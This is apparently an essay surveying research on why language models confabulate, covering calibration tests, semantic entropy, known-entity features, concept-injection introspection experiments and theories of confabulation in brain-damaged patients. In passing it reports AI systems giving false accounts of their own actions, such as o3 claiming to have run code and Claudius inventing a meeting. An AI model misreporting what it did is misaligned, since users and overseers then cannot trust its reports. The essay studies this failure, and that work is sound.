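Providers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, so most recent tests rely on the confidence stated in a model's answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 15 models. Some questions asked for exact calculations or the outcome of a physical scenario. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for information the model could not have, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

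A model's Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over its answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last by a wide margin with 0.367. The Brier score also rewards being right, so some of these differences reflect knowledge and not just self-assessment.

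On the kiosk questions, the better models mostly stated a confidence of about 25%, which amounts to admitting that they had no idea. They were right more often than that, presumably because the wrong options were not all equally plausible. So a current model can state that it is guessing, at least when a low number is an acceptable answer and the format, unlike ordinary conversation, requires a number.

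Models seem to be less well calibrated on mathematical proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence, and found none of them well calibrated overall. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came closest, with average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. At the highest confidence ratings, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, but most of the models were overconfident.

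A model's apparent calibration also depends on how hard the test is. In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol read values from charts with 97.1% accuracy and stated 97.9% confidence on average, so its confidence almost matched its accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was right just as often but stated only 89.3% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence but was right 84.3% of the time. When the models then had to find linked facts in a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 82.9%, or 78.9% when the folder also contained irrelevant files.

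Sánchez reports that models in the document test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A model that always states 98% confidence will look well calibrated on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one, without assessing any of its answers. The document test had only 41 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but users can't rely on stated confidence to spot errors if it is the same for right and wrong answers.

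### Measuring the spread of meanings

If a model's words are unreliable, its repeated answers may be more informative. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a method. They ask a model the same question about ten times. Another program then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is:

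SE = − Σ_c p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the model's probability that falls in group c. A simpler version just counts answers. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up as it goes.

For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model, what the protein STARD10 does. In one answer it regulated the cell's internal skeleton, in another it blocked an enzyme involved in cell division, and in a third it controlled the breakdown of fats. Each answer was detailed and fluent. A reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that the next would be different. (The protein actually transports fats.)

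Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and measuring the spread of exact wordings gave 0.691. Developers had trained all of these models to follow instructions, so that later training had not removed the signal. The method sometimes makes mistakes, as when the grouping program raised a false alarm by treating a model's answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different launch dates for a television service.

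Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in a narrower sense than usual, for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They acknowledge that semantic entropy is low when a model has learned a common misconception, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It would also be low if Gemini answered "2024" in every sample, or if o3 always claimed to have run its code. The method may therefore miss some of the most persistent false accounts.

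### Confidence borrowed from a false context

A false statement in the conversation can also make a model more confident. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Asked who was president of the United States, the model answered "Joe Biden". After being told that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", and its scores for the first token of the answer were higher than before.

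Zhou and colleagues tested this on three small models. They took questions with supporting passages, had another model rewrite some of the passages to be misleading, and collected 15 answers in each condition. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without help, a misleading passage could make most of its answers wrong. The model's measured uncertainty fell, even though the passage conflicted with what it knew.

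The researchers adapted a prompt that tells a model to answer strictly from the sources provided, so a model that names Oliver Trump may only be following instructions. Still, a model's own false claims, such as Claudius's about Sarah, might raise its confidence in the same way. Zhou and colleagues express this concern about outputs that are fed back to a model as context, though their experiment used passages written by another model.

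They also tried to detect wrong answers in three ways. They averaged the token probabilities, asked the model whether its answer was true, and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the three models.

| Method | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.55–0.60 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.64–0.76 |
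| Asking the model | 0.53–0.60 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Probe, averaged over several tokens | 0.73–0.76 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.70–0.83 |

On common misconceptions, asking the model was barely better than chance, while the probe found a good deal of information about whether the answer was right. On trivia, the probe added almost nothing to the token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues therefore show that someone with access to the activations can partly detect a model's mistakes, but not that the model can detect them itself. The comparison also didn't use the misleading passages, so it doesn't show whether a probe would have caught the Oliver Trump answer.

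A probe can also mislead, because it learns from labelled examples and may pick up something about the questions instead of the model's own assessment. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes work by Hadas Orgad and others in which the internal patterns that accompany errors change with how a model encodes its knowledge. A probe that works on trivia may therefore fail on other kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier got worse when new questions differed from its training questions.

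### The known-entity signal

Anthropic has found part of a mechanism that connects what a model knows to whether it answers. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they influence one another.

In this model, declining to answer is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question, and pushes the model towards saying it has too little information. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the default, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them strongly enough, and the model declines.

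The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features directly for Michael Batkin, and the model quite consistently answered that he played chess. The change turned on the signal that normally permits an answer without adding any information about Batkin, so the model made one up.

This can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. The guess was sensible because Karpathy works in that field. The model's "known entity" features were weakly active because it recognised his name, and when the researchers suppressed them, it eventually declined to answer.

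Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found independent support for this kind of signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they identified directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish people and things it can recall facts about from those it can't. Pushing the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't.

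Pretraining rewards a guess at every token, so it is hard to see how it would teach a model to decline by default. Anthropic attributes this default to its training against hallucination, which it calls relatively successful but imperfect. If that is right, imitation of human text explains why the chess answer sounds plausible, but whether the model answers at all depends on a mechanism that later training helped build. A model that is generally reluctant to guess can still invent an answer when this mechanism mistakenly lets it respond.

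This account of how models confabulate is incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even when Anthropic studied it, and the examples are short questions about people. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artifacts of the tools. Some interventions had to be surprisingly strong, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. The experiments also don't show that a similar gate exists for questions about what the model itself just did.

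### When the words are at fault

A model can fail to report its uncertainty, or its knowledge can be wrong. If its repeated answers or internal activity show that it is guessing, but it still writes one exact date, it has a usable signal of uncertainty that it doesn't express. If every measure points to the same false answer, asking the model to be more candid won't help, because it has no sign of uncertainty to report.

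Imitation is a good explanation for why a model fails to report its uncertainty, and better training could help by teaching the model to put its internal signal of uncertainty into words. A lack of knowledge needs a different remedy, such as the search engine that finally changed Gemini's answer.

The Karpathy example doesn't fit neatly into either category. The model lacked the fact, but its signal for detecting such gaps also wrongly indicated that it could answer. Training the model to report its signals more faithfully would therefore not have helped. Whether one finds a signal also depends on where one looks. On common misconceptions, the token probabilities and the model's own verdict were close to useless, but the probes still detected some signal.

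Google could easily measure how much probability Gemini gives to 2024 being the current year. One small open model, after fine-tuning, gave the year it stated a probability of only about 60%. If Gemini's probability for 2024 was similarly low, Gemini had a reason to hedge when Karpathy showed it the newspapers, but not if the probability was 99.99%.

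## Can a model notice that something has gone wrong in its own processing?

Researchers can use semantic entropy, probes and the known-entity features to detect that a model is guessing. But to admit that it is lost, the model has to detect such a signal itself and report it. Simply asking it about its inner state is a poor test, because human writing is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can write a convincing description without checking its own processing. To judge the model's report, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, which they can arrange by altering its processing themselves.

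### Planting a thought

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Concept injection adds a second list of numbers, a vector that stands for some concept, to the activations at one layer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained these vectors by recording a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracting the average for the same request about other words:

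v(bread) = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

new activations = old activations + α · v(bread)

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The input text stays the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the injection.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to notice a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had started writing about bread for no reason could have worked out from its own words that someone had interfered.

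Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the commercial models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections overwhelmed it. With "vegetables", for example, it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

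Even the successful replies probably contain some invention. When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. Lindsey can verify that the model noticed something and named the right concept, but he can't verify the other details, and he warns that such details may be confabulated.

The question also contained a large hint. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and in 20% of trials without one. But only two of those 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A model that gets lost during a task also hasn't been told what kind of fault to look for.

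### Putting "bread" in the model's mouth

Lindsey's most useful experiment for understanding invented reasons uses prefilling, in which a user writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer "bread", which had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say "bread" or had said it by accident. The model correctly said it was an accident.

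The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by comparing the word with what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the conversation and injected the "bread" vector while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. The visible text was identical, but this time the model accepted the word as its intended answer.

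The model then made up a reason why it had thought of the word. In the "bread" case, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. In a second example, with a different word, the reason was plausible enough that the model stated it confidently.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept made the model disown the forced word less often than injecting an unrelated concept did. Injecting the matching concept after the forced word did not have this effect, so the model seems to rely on activations from before the word appeared. The measure slightly overcounts acceptance because it includes cases like "bread", in which the model first accepted the word as its own and then backtracked.

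The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" was a reasonable mistake, since Lindsey had falsified the evidence. The reason it gave for choosing the word is harder to excuse, because it could have answered that it seemed to have meant the word but didn't know why. Its check on its own intention worked, in the sense that it responded to the planted evidence, but it still invented a reason. A failure of self-monitoring therefore can't fully explain invented reasons. The imitation argument explains this case better, because people who mean to say a word can usually say what made them think of it.

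This kind of check would not have helped Claudius either, because it detects only text that someone else has inserted into the model's output. Claudius wrote the sentence about Sarah itself, so the sentence would presumably have matched its earlier activations.

### A check that runs only on request

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the mechanism in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why that food was interesting, but started the model's answer with "Haggis is". They also told it to finish the answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

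As the model reads a question, it caches intermediate results, which include a rough plan for its answer. The question determines this plan, so it isn't a private record. G. and Lindsey replaced the cached results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", so that the stored plan matched the forced words. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Afterwards, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

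The opposite swap could make the model report a prefill that had never happened. G. and Lindsey let the model choose a food freely, then changed its stored plan to haggis. They got this result in all eight topics they tried, although the timing of the swap mattered.

The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just as the model began its verdict. So the model compares the plan with the text only when it is about to report on them. The model also has a second signal that works without a request. Each unexpected token registers internally as a surprise and makes the model's next predictions less certain. But when G. and Lindsey transferred only the part of the swap that involved this signal, the verdict did not change.

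A model can therefore detect that its text has taken an unexpected turn without using that information when someone asks what happened. This makes the self-monitoring explanation more specific than "nothing checks the next sentence", but the evidence comes from simple prompts and an old model. G. and Lindsey did not test long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with files and tool results, as happened in the shop.

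### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in 53.9% of its usable replies, and Llama in 31.7%. Both models were much worse at identifying the thought. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%.

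"Apple" made up 3,542 of the 4,733 wrong concepts Qwen named (74.8%). It was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no connection to the injected concept. Qwen seems to fall back on a standard example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word". This doesn't explain Llama's "apple" answers, because Llama hardly ever answers that prompt with "apple".

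Three further experiments support the idea that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes:

- In Qwen, "apple" and other wrong answers appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct answers took longer, from about 15 words to about 43 depending on the layer.
- Stopping the injection before Qwen began to reply barely changed how often it claimed detection. But it mentioned the concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
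- Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the conversation beforehand by replacing the model's "Ok" with, for instance, "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4.

On this account, the model can detect that something is wrong without detecting what it is. It names the concept correctly only later, perhaps because the injection keeps pushing its output towards that concept until it writes the word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a theory that people also notice something real and then make up the details.

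Qwen's answer, "apple", is a small but unusually clear confabulation. Qwen could have truthfully said that it noticed something odd but couldn't identify it. It was asked what the thought was about, but it didn't have to guess. Qwen couldn't name the concept because it lacked the information, but only a habit of completing the answer explains why it said "apple" anyway.

### Does injection just make "yes" likelier?

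A sceptic can explain the detections without assuming that the model notices anything wrong. Adding a large vector to a model's activations disrupts its processing, which may make it say yes more often to every question it would normally answer with no, including the one about injected thoughts.

The absence of false positives doesn't answer this objection. If injection causes the bias, a model with no injection will have no bias and will correctly output "no". The result only rules out a model that reports detecting thoughts because the prompt suggests it. Some of the samples are also small: Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 trials without injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama, and zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

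A better control is to inject a concept and ask about something else. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Injection made "yes" more likely for these questions too, and that general shift accounted for the whole effect, so the sceptic was right about this model. But it is a small model. Lindsey found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found very little in their two large models. With an injection, Qwen answered "yes" to the underwater question 0.4% of the time, but it claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, which may be because the injected concept was apples.

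Lederman and Mahowald then made the control questions look more like the real one. They kept the story about a researcher who intervenes in half of the trials but changed what the researcher was supposedly doing. At one of its most sensitive settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

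Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether a *different* model had received an injected thought, though the models had no evidence about this. At many layers, the injected models said yes about the other model as often as about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a bias towards "yes" in this kind of prompt may explain the detections at those layers. At other layers, the rate of "yes" answers about the model itself stayed well above the rates for all the controls. In an earlier version of their paper, they took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt lowered the rate even when the question was about the model itself.

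So part of the effect is a bias whose size depends on the wording, but there is evidence that this bias doesn't explain all of it. If a single "yes" direction in the activations were responsible, a vector that pushed a model towards claiming detection would push it away when reversed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma3-27B, using the difference vectors between pairs of concepts that the model detected easily. For 23.3% of the pairs, the vector and its reverse both triggered detection.

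Another way round the problem is to avoid yes-or-no questions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asked the model which position it was. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, which a general tendency to say yes can't explain.

### A warning light or introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, grant that models detect injections and ask what exactly they detect. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true at the same times, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model is tracking. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put instructions in the prompt such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They then offered the model three answers.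 With one version of the wording, Llama-3.1-70B replied as follows:

| Researchers' action | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added obsessive instructions | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reported interference in about 78% of trials with an injection and 34% of trials with no interference, so it was clearly sensitive to injections. But it was almost as likely to attribute the interference to the prompt as to an injected thought. Other models that had passed the original test also failed this one. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

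In the bottom row, the evidence of manipulation was written in the prompt in plain English, yet more than half the time the model answered that nothing had happened. This is a more ordinary failure, because the model only had to read the prompt. Claudius similarly overlooked its own instructions when it described its blazer.

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. If a report is introspective when it depends on the internal state it describes, the detections that survive the controls qualify, at least as reports that something is off. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent that state *as* its own. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large. Lindsey's definition includes a similar requirement, and Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence that it is met.

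The weaker kind would be enough to address the problem of excuses. A car's warning light is useful to drivers even though it involves no understanding of engines. A model could honestly say "something seems wrong here" based on an equally crude signal, as long as it didn't go on to invent a reason.

### What imitation leaves out

Imitation training does not seem to be enough to teach a model to notice trouble in its own processing. Base models have only that training, and the ones Lindsey tested could not do it. Neither could the base version of Gemma3-27B. Macar and colleagues found that it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. It had learned what such a claim looks like, but made it whether or not a thought had been injected.

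They then tested the versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that the Allen Institute publishes from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning did not produce the ability, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) did. To find out why, they trained the fine-tuned model in several ways on 5,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a score above zero means that the model could tell the two kinds of trial apart.

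| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Published model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Published model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Further imitation of the better replies only | −13.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for the imitation argument. Training the model to copy the better replies word by word left it unable to tell when someone had tampered with it, while training it to prefer those replies over worse ones gave it some ability to do so. Training on any one type of data worked to some extent, so the subject of the replies hardly mattered. Macar and colleagues don't know why comparing better and worse replies helps. The effect is surprising because the same kind of training made Mistral-7B's answers less well calibrated.

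Later training teaches the model, among other things, to answer "no" by default. Macar and colleagues found "gate" features in Gemma that promote this answer, much like the default that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about unknown people. An injection activates many weaker features, which together turn the gates down. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This gating was much weaker in the base model.

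Later training also seems to hide some of the ability it creates. Chat models learn to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that they also learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. False alarms also rose, from none to 7.3%, so a little of the gain may come from a greater tendency to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in Qwen and Llama. When these models denied noticing anything after an injection, their middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this preference.

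These results support the claim that imitating human text doesn't teach a model to notice its own faults, but they don't show that imitation can't teach this. In their last experiment, Macar and colleagues added one trainable vector to Gemma and trained the vector on 8,000 examples with fixed replies. The reply was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and the concept's name if they had injected a concept, and a denial if they hadn't. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 points and correct naming by about 55, with no false alarms.

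This also trained the model to reproduce given text, but the text matched what was happening inside the model, as Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" replies did. Macar and colleagues could write such examples only because they had tampered with the model themselves and knew the right answer each time.

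## Do theories of confabulation in brain-damaged patients explain what models do?

Neurologists have long studied people with brain damage who invent explanations. Some of these patients do not know where they are or what they did yesterday, yet they answer questions fluently and without meaning to deceive. If a theory about these patients also fitted language models, it would suggest what a confabulating model lacks.

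### A psychiatrist at work and a friend who did not exist

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery burst in her brain. She believed she worked there and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both women should have been able to tell from their surroundings that they were not at work, but neither gave up her belief.

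Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to the neurology department. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

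MG explained an awkward fact with an ordinary event that never took place, much as Claudius did when it invented a meeting with Anthropic security.

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the full syndrome more than a century ago. In Schnider's summary, the patients act on false ideas, which mostly come from their old habits, and justify their actions with invented stories. They form few new memories and are disoriented about the time, the place and their own situation. Claudius fits most of this description. It promised deliveries in person, defended its claims with stories, depended on notes for its memory and was wrong about what it was. Unlike most of the patients' false ideas, however, its claim about wearing a blazer did not come from an old habit.

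### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer separated dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces how this became the distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation, which Michael Kopelman introduced in 1987 after studying patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. A provoked confabulation is a false answer to a question, and healthy people sometimes give one too. A spontaneous confabulation comes without prompting. Dalla Barba and La Corte find the distinction useful but say that many cases fit neither type. In their group's studies, under 5% of confabulations were bizarre, and most were plausible routines that the patient mistook for particular events.

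By this standard, o3's excuse about the clipboard was provoked. The Sarah case looks more spontaneous, but the distinction is less clear for a model because everything it writes is a response to some text.

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, turned Kopelman's criteria into measurements. It analysed 200 replies that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, gave to trivia questions with its reasoning switched on or off. The study treated low uncertainty about each next token as confident delivery, extra detail as storytelling, and a gap between the model's stated and measured confidence as failed self-monitoring.

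With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. With reasoning on, it refused none, answered 17% correctly and confabulated on 66%. The study classed the confabulations as spontaneous in 29% of the replies and provoked in 37%.

The contrast is too large to be a sampling fluke, but such a small study can't show that reasoning makes models confabulate. It covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which can't store much trivia. DeepSeek had trained this model to copy the replies of its larger R1 model, which begin with reasoning, so its training hadn't prepared it to answer with the reasoning switched off. That may have caused the refusals. The researchers also checked their six categories against only 50 hand-labelled replies. "Spontaneous" here means only confident and elaborate. Every reply answered a direct question, so Kopelman would presumably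 have called them all provoked.

The study rightly points out that a model that refuses two thirds of the questions can have the same accuracy as one that makes up answers to two thirds of them.

### Memories that belong to another day

Schnider's theory is that confabulating patients have lost a filter. A thought might be a memory, a plan or a fact about the present. In a healthy brain, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, flags thoughts that don't belong to the present. According to Schnider's recordings of brain activity, it does this within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises what the thought is about.

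He tests the filter with a long series of pictures. The subject says "yes" whenever a picture has already appeared in the series. Later the subject sees the same pictures again, and has to say "yes" only to those that have appeared earlier in this second run. The first time a picture of a kettle appears in the second run, it looks familiar, but the right answer is "no".

Healthy people do this easily, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do no worse in the second run than in the first. Confabulating patients say "yes" to more and more pictures that are merely familiar. Those who make more of these mistakes are more disoriented about the date, the place and their situation. Patients stop confabulating when they can do the task again.

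Schnider also thinks the filter depends on the ability to learn when an expected event doesn't happen. The psychiatrist kept looking for her patients at the clinic even though she never found them there. In another experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a mark on its nose. The confabulating patients learned the rule as well as the others did, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the mark stopped appearing on the first.

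When Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper by Andrej Karpathy, its mistake resembled the one with the kettle, because in both cases familiarity was enough to prompt an answer. But Schnider's filter lets every thought through unless a signal excludes it, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds an answer unless a signal permits one.

Gemini's mistake of taking 2024 for the present also resembles the errors that Schnider's theory explains, but Gemini corrected itself after a single web search, which patients without the filter find hard to do. Claudius is difficult for the theory in another way, because its false claims had never been true of it, while the patients' false ideas were once true of them. The theory applies to a model only if we count the training text as the model's past. The failure is then to treat what was true of human writers as true of the model now. That explanation is close to the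 persona theory, and the brain research adds little to it.

Dalla Barba's theory is that confabulating patients still have "temporal consciousness", the ability to place events in their own past, present and future, but that it malfunctions. He and La Corte distinguish this ability from impersonal knowledge, such as who is president. When a doctor asked CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, how her illness had begun, she said that she had had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Across several studies, 20 patients with different kinds of brain damage confabulated about their past, present and future when they answered a standard set of questions, the Confabulation Battery.

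The theory implies that someone who has completely lost the personal sense of time should not confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte locate this sense in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is needed to form new memories. They say that patients whose hippocampus is destroyed on both sides know facts about their lives but remember no episodes, and do not confabulate. Schnider disagrees and says that even extensive damage to the hippocampus does not protect against confabulation.

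A language model has more in common with these amnesic patients than with MG. It knows a great deal about the world, but the only events in its own past are those in its context window. If Dalla Barba's theory applied to models, they should state facts readily and have no personal past to make mistakes about. Claudius's contract signing and o3's phone calls are evidence against this. Dalla Barba's description of what patients confabulate fits models better than his explanation does. The models took other people's routines, signing a contract and losing something from a clipboard, and reported them as single events.

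### Searching, checking and wanting

Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa treat remembering as a search followed by a check on what it finds. If the search goes wrong and the check is weak, the person accepts a false memory. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* associates this theory particularly with provoked confabulations, which arise when someone tries to recall something from a poor memory.

The theory predicts mistakes about any subject that requires a search, not only the patient's own life. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, AB, who also confabulated about general knowledge. A faulty sense of personal time would not easily explain that. However, AB is only one case, and cancer had probably made her confabulation worse.

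Gilboa's group tests the check with pictures that resemble ones the subject has seen. In healthy people, spotting a lookalike and spotting a memory from the wrong time both produce an electrical signal after 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with opposite polarity. Schnider concludes that the brain checks separately whether a memory is accurate and whether it applies now. If so, he and Gilboa may each be right about different patients.

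Of the theories about memory, the idea of a faulty control on what gets through transfers to models most easily, because it needs no sense of time. A model asked for a stranger's birthday produces a candidate date, and nothing rejects it. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found internal directions linked to made-up facts about unknown people and things. These directions are much like those that Ferrando and colleagues identified, and they fit the idea of a faulty control.

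The comparison with patients is weaker for the check itself. GPT-4 rejected most of its own snowballed claims when shown them separately, which a patient with a damaged check should not be able to do. GPT-4's check worked but nothing had triggered it, much as Llama compares its plan with its text only when someone asks for a report.

Another group of theories explains confabulation by what it does for the patient. Aikaterini Fotopoulou noticed that patients' false memories tend to be more pleasant than the truth, and proposed that wishes bias what an amnesic person recalls. An older version, going back to Bonhoeffer, is that patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) tested whether pleasant emotion affects the filter in Schnider's theory, and found that it did not. Wishes might still influence which false memory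 comes up.

If patients were hiding gaps in their memory, they should also make up answers to questions nobody could be expected to answer. Dalla Barba and La Corte object that confabulating patients say "I don't know" to such questions, as healthy people do. Other research found that Korsakoff patients did confabulate answers to them, so the evidence is mixed.

Some of the models' stories are flattering, such as o3's claim to have spent a weekend reading. As far as anyone knows, a model has no embarrassment to avoid, but a grader that rewards signs of hard work could produce the same bias. Other inventions are unpleasant, and the clearest examples come from tests in which a model has to describe a picture that nobody sent.

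### Blind patients who describe what they see

People with Anton's syndrome have lost their sight through damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but insist that they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) reports on an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied being blind and made up descriptions of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could identify objects only by touch. He said he could see, and wrongly described what the doctors held up. In *Facial blindsight*, a patient called A.M. heard someone nearby and said the person was wearing red clothes and a green hat.

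The syndrome supports the philosopher William Hirstein's two-stage account of confabulation. First, something such as damage to memory or vision produces a false report, and then a process that should have rejected the report fails to do so. If he is right, blindness alone should not be enough to make patients deny that they are blind. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* notes that most people with this kind of blindness do not deny it, and counts fewer than 30 published cases of the syndrome since 1965. The patient it describes also had extensive damage further forward in the brain, in the right frontal and parietal lobes.

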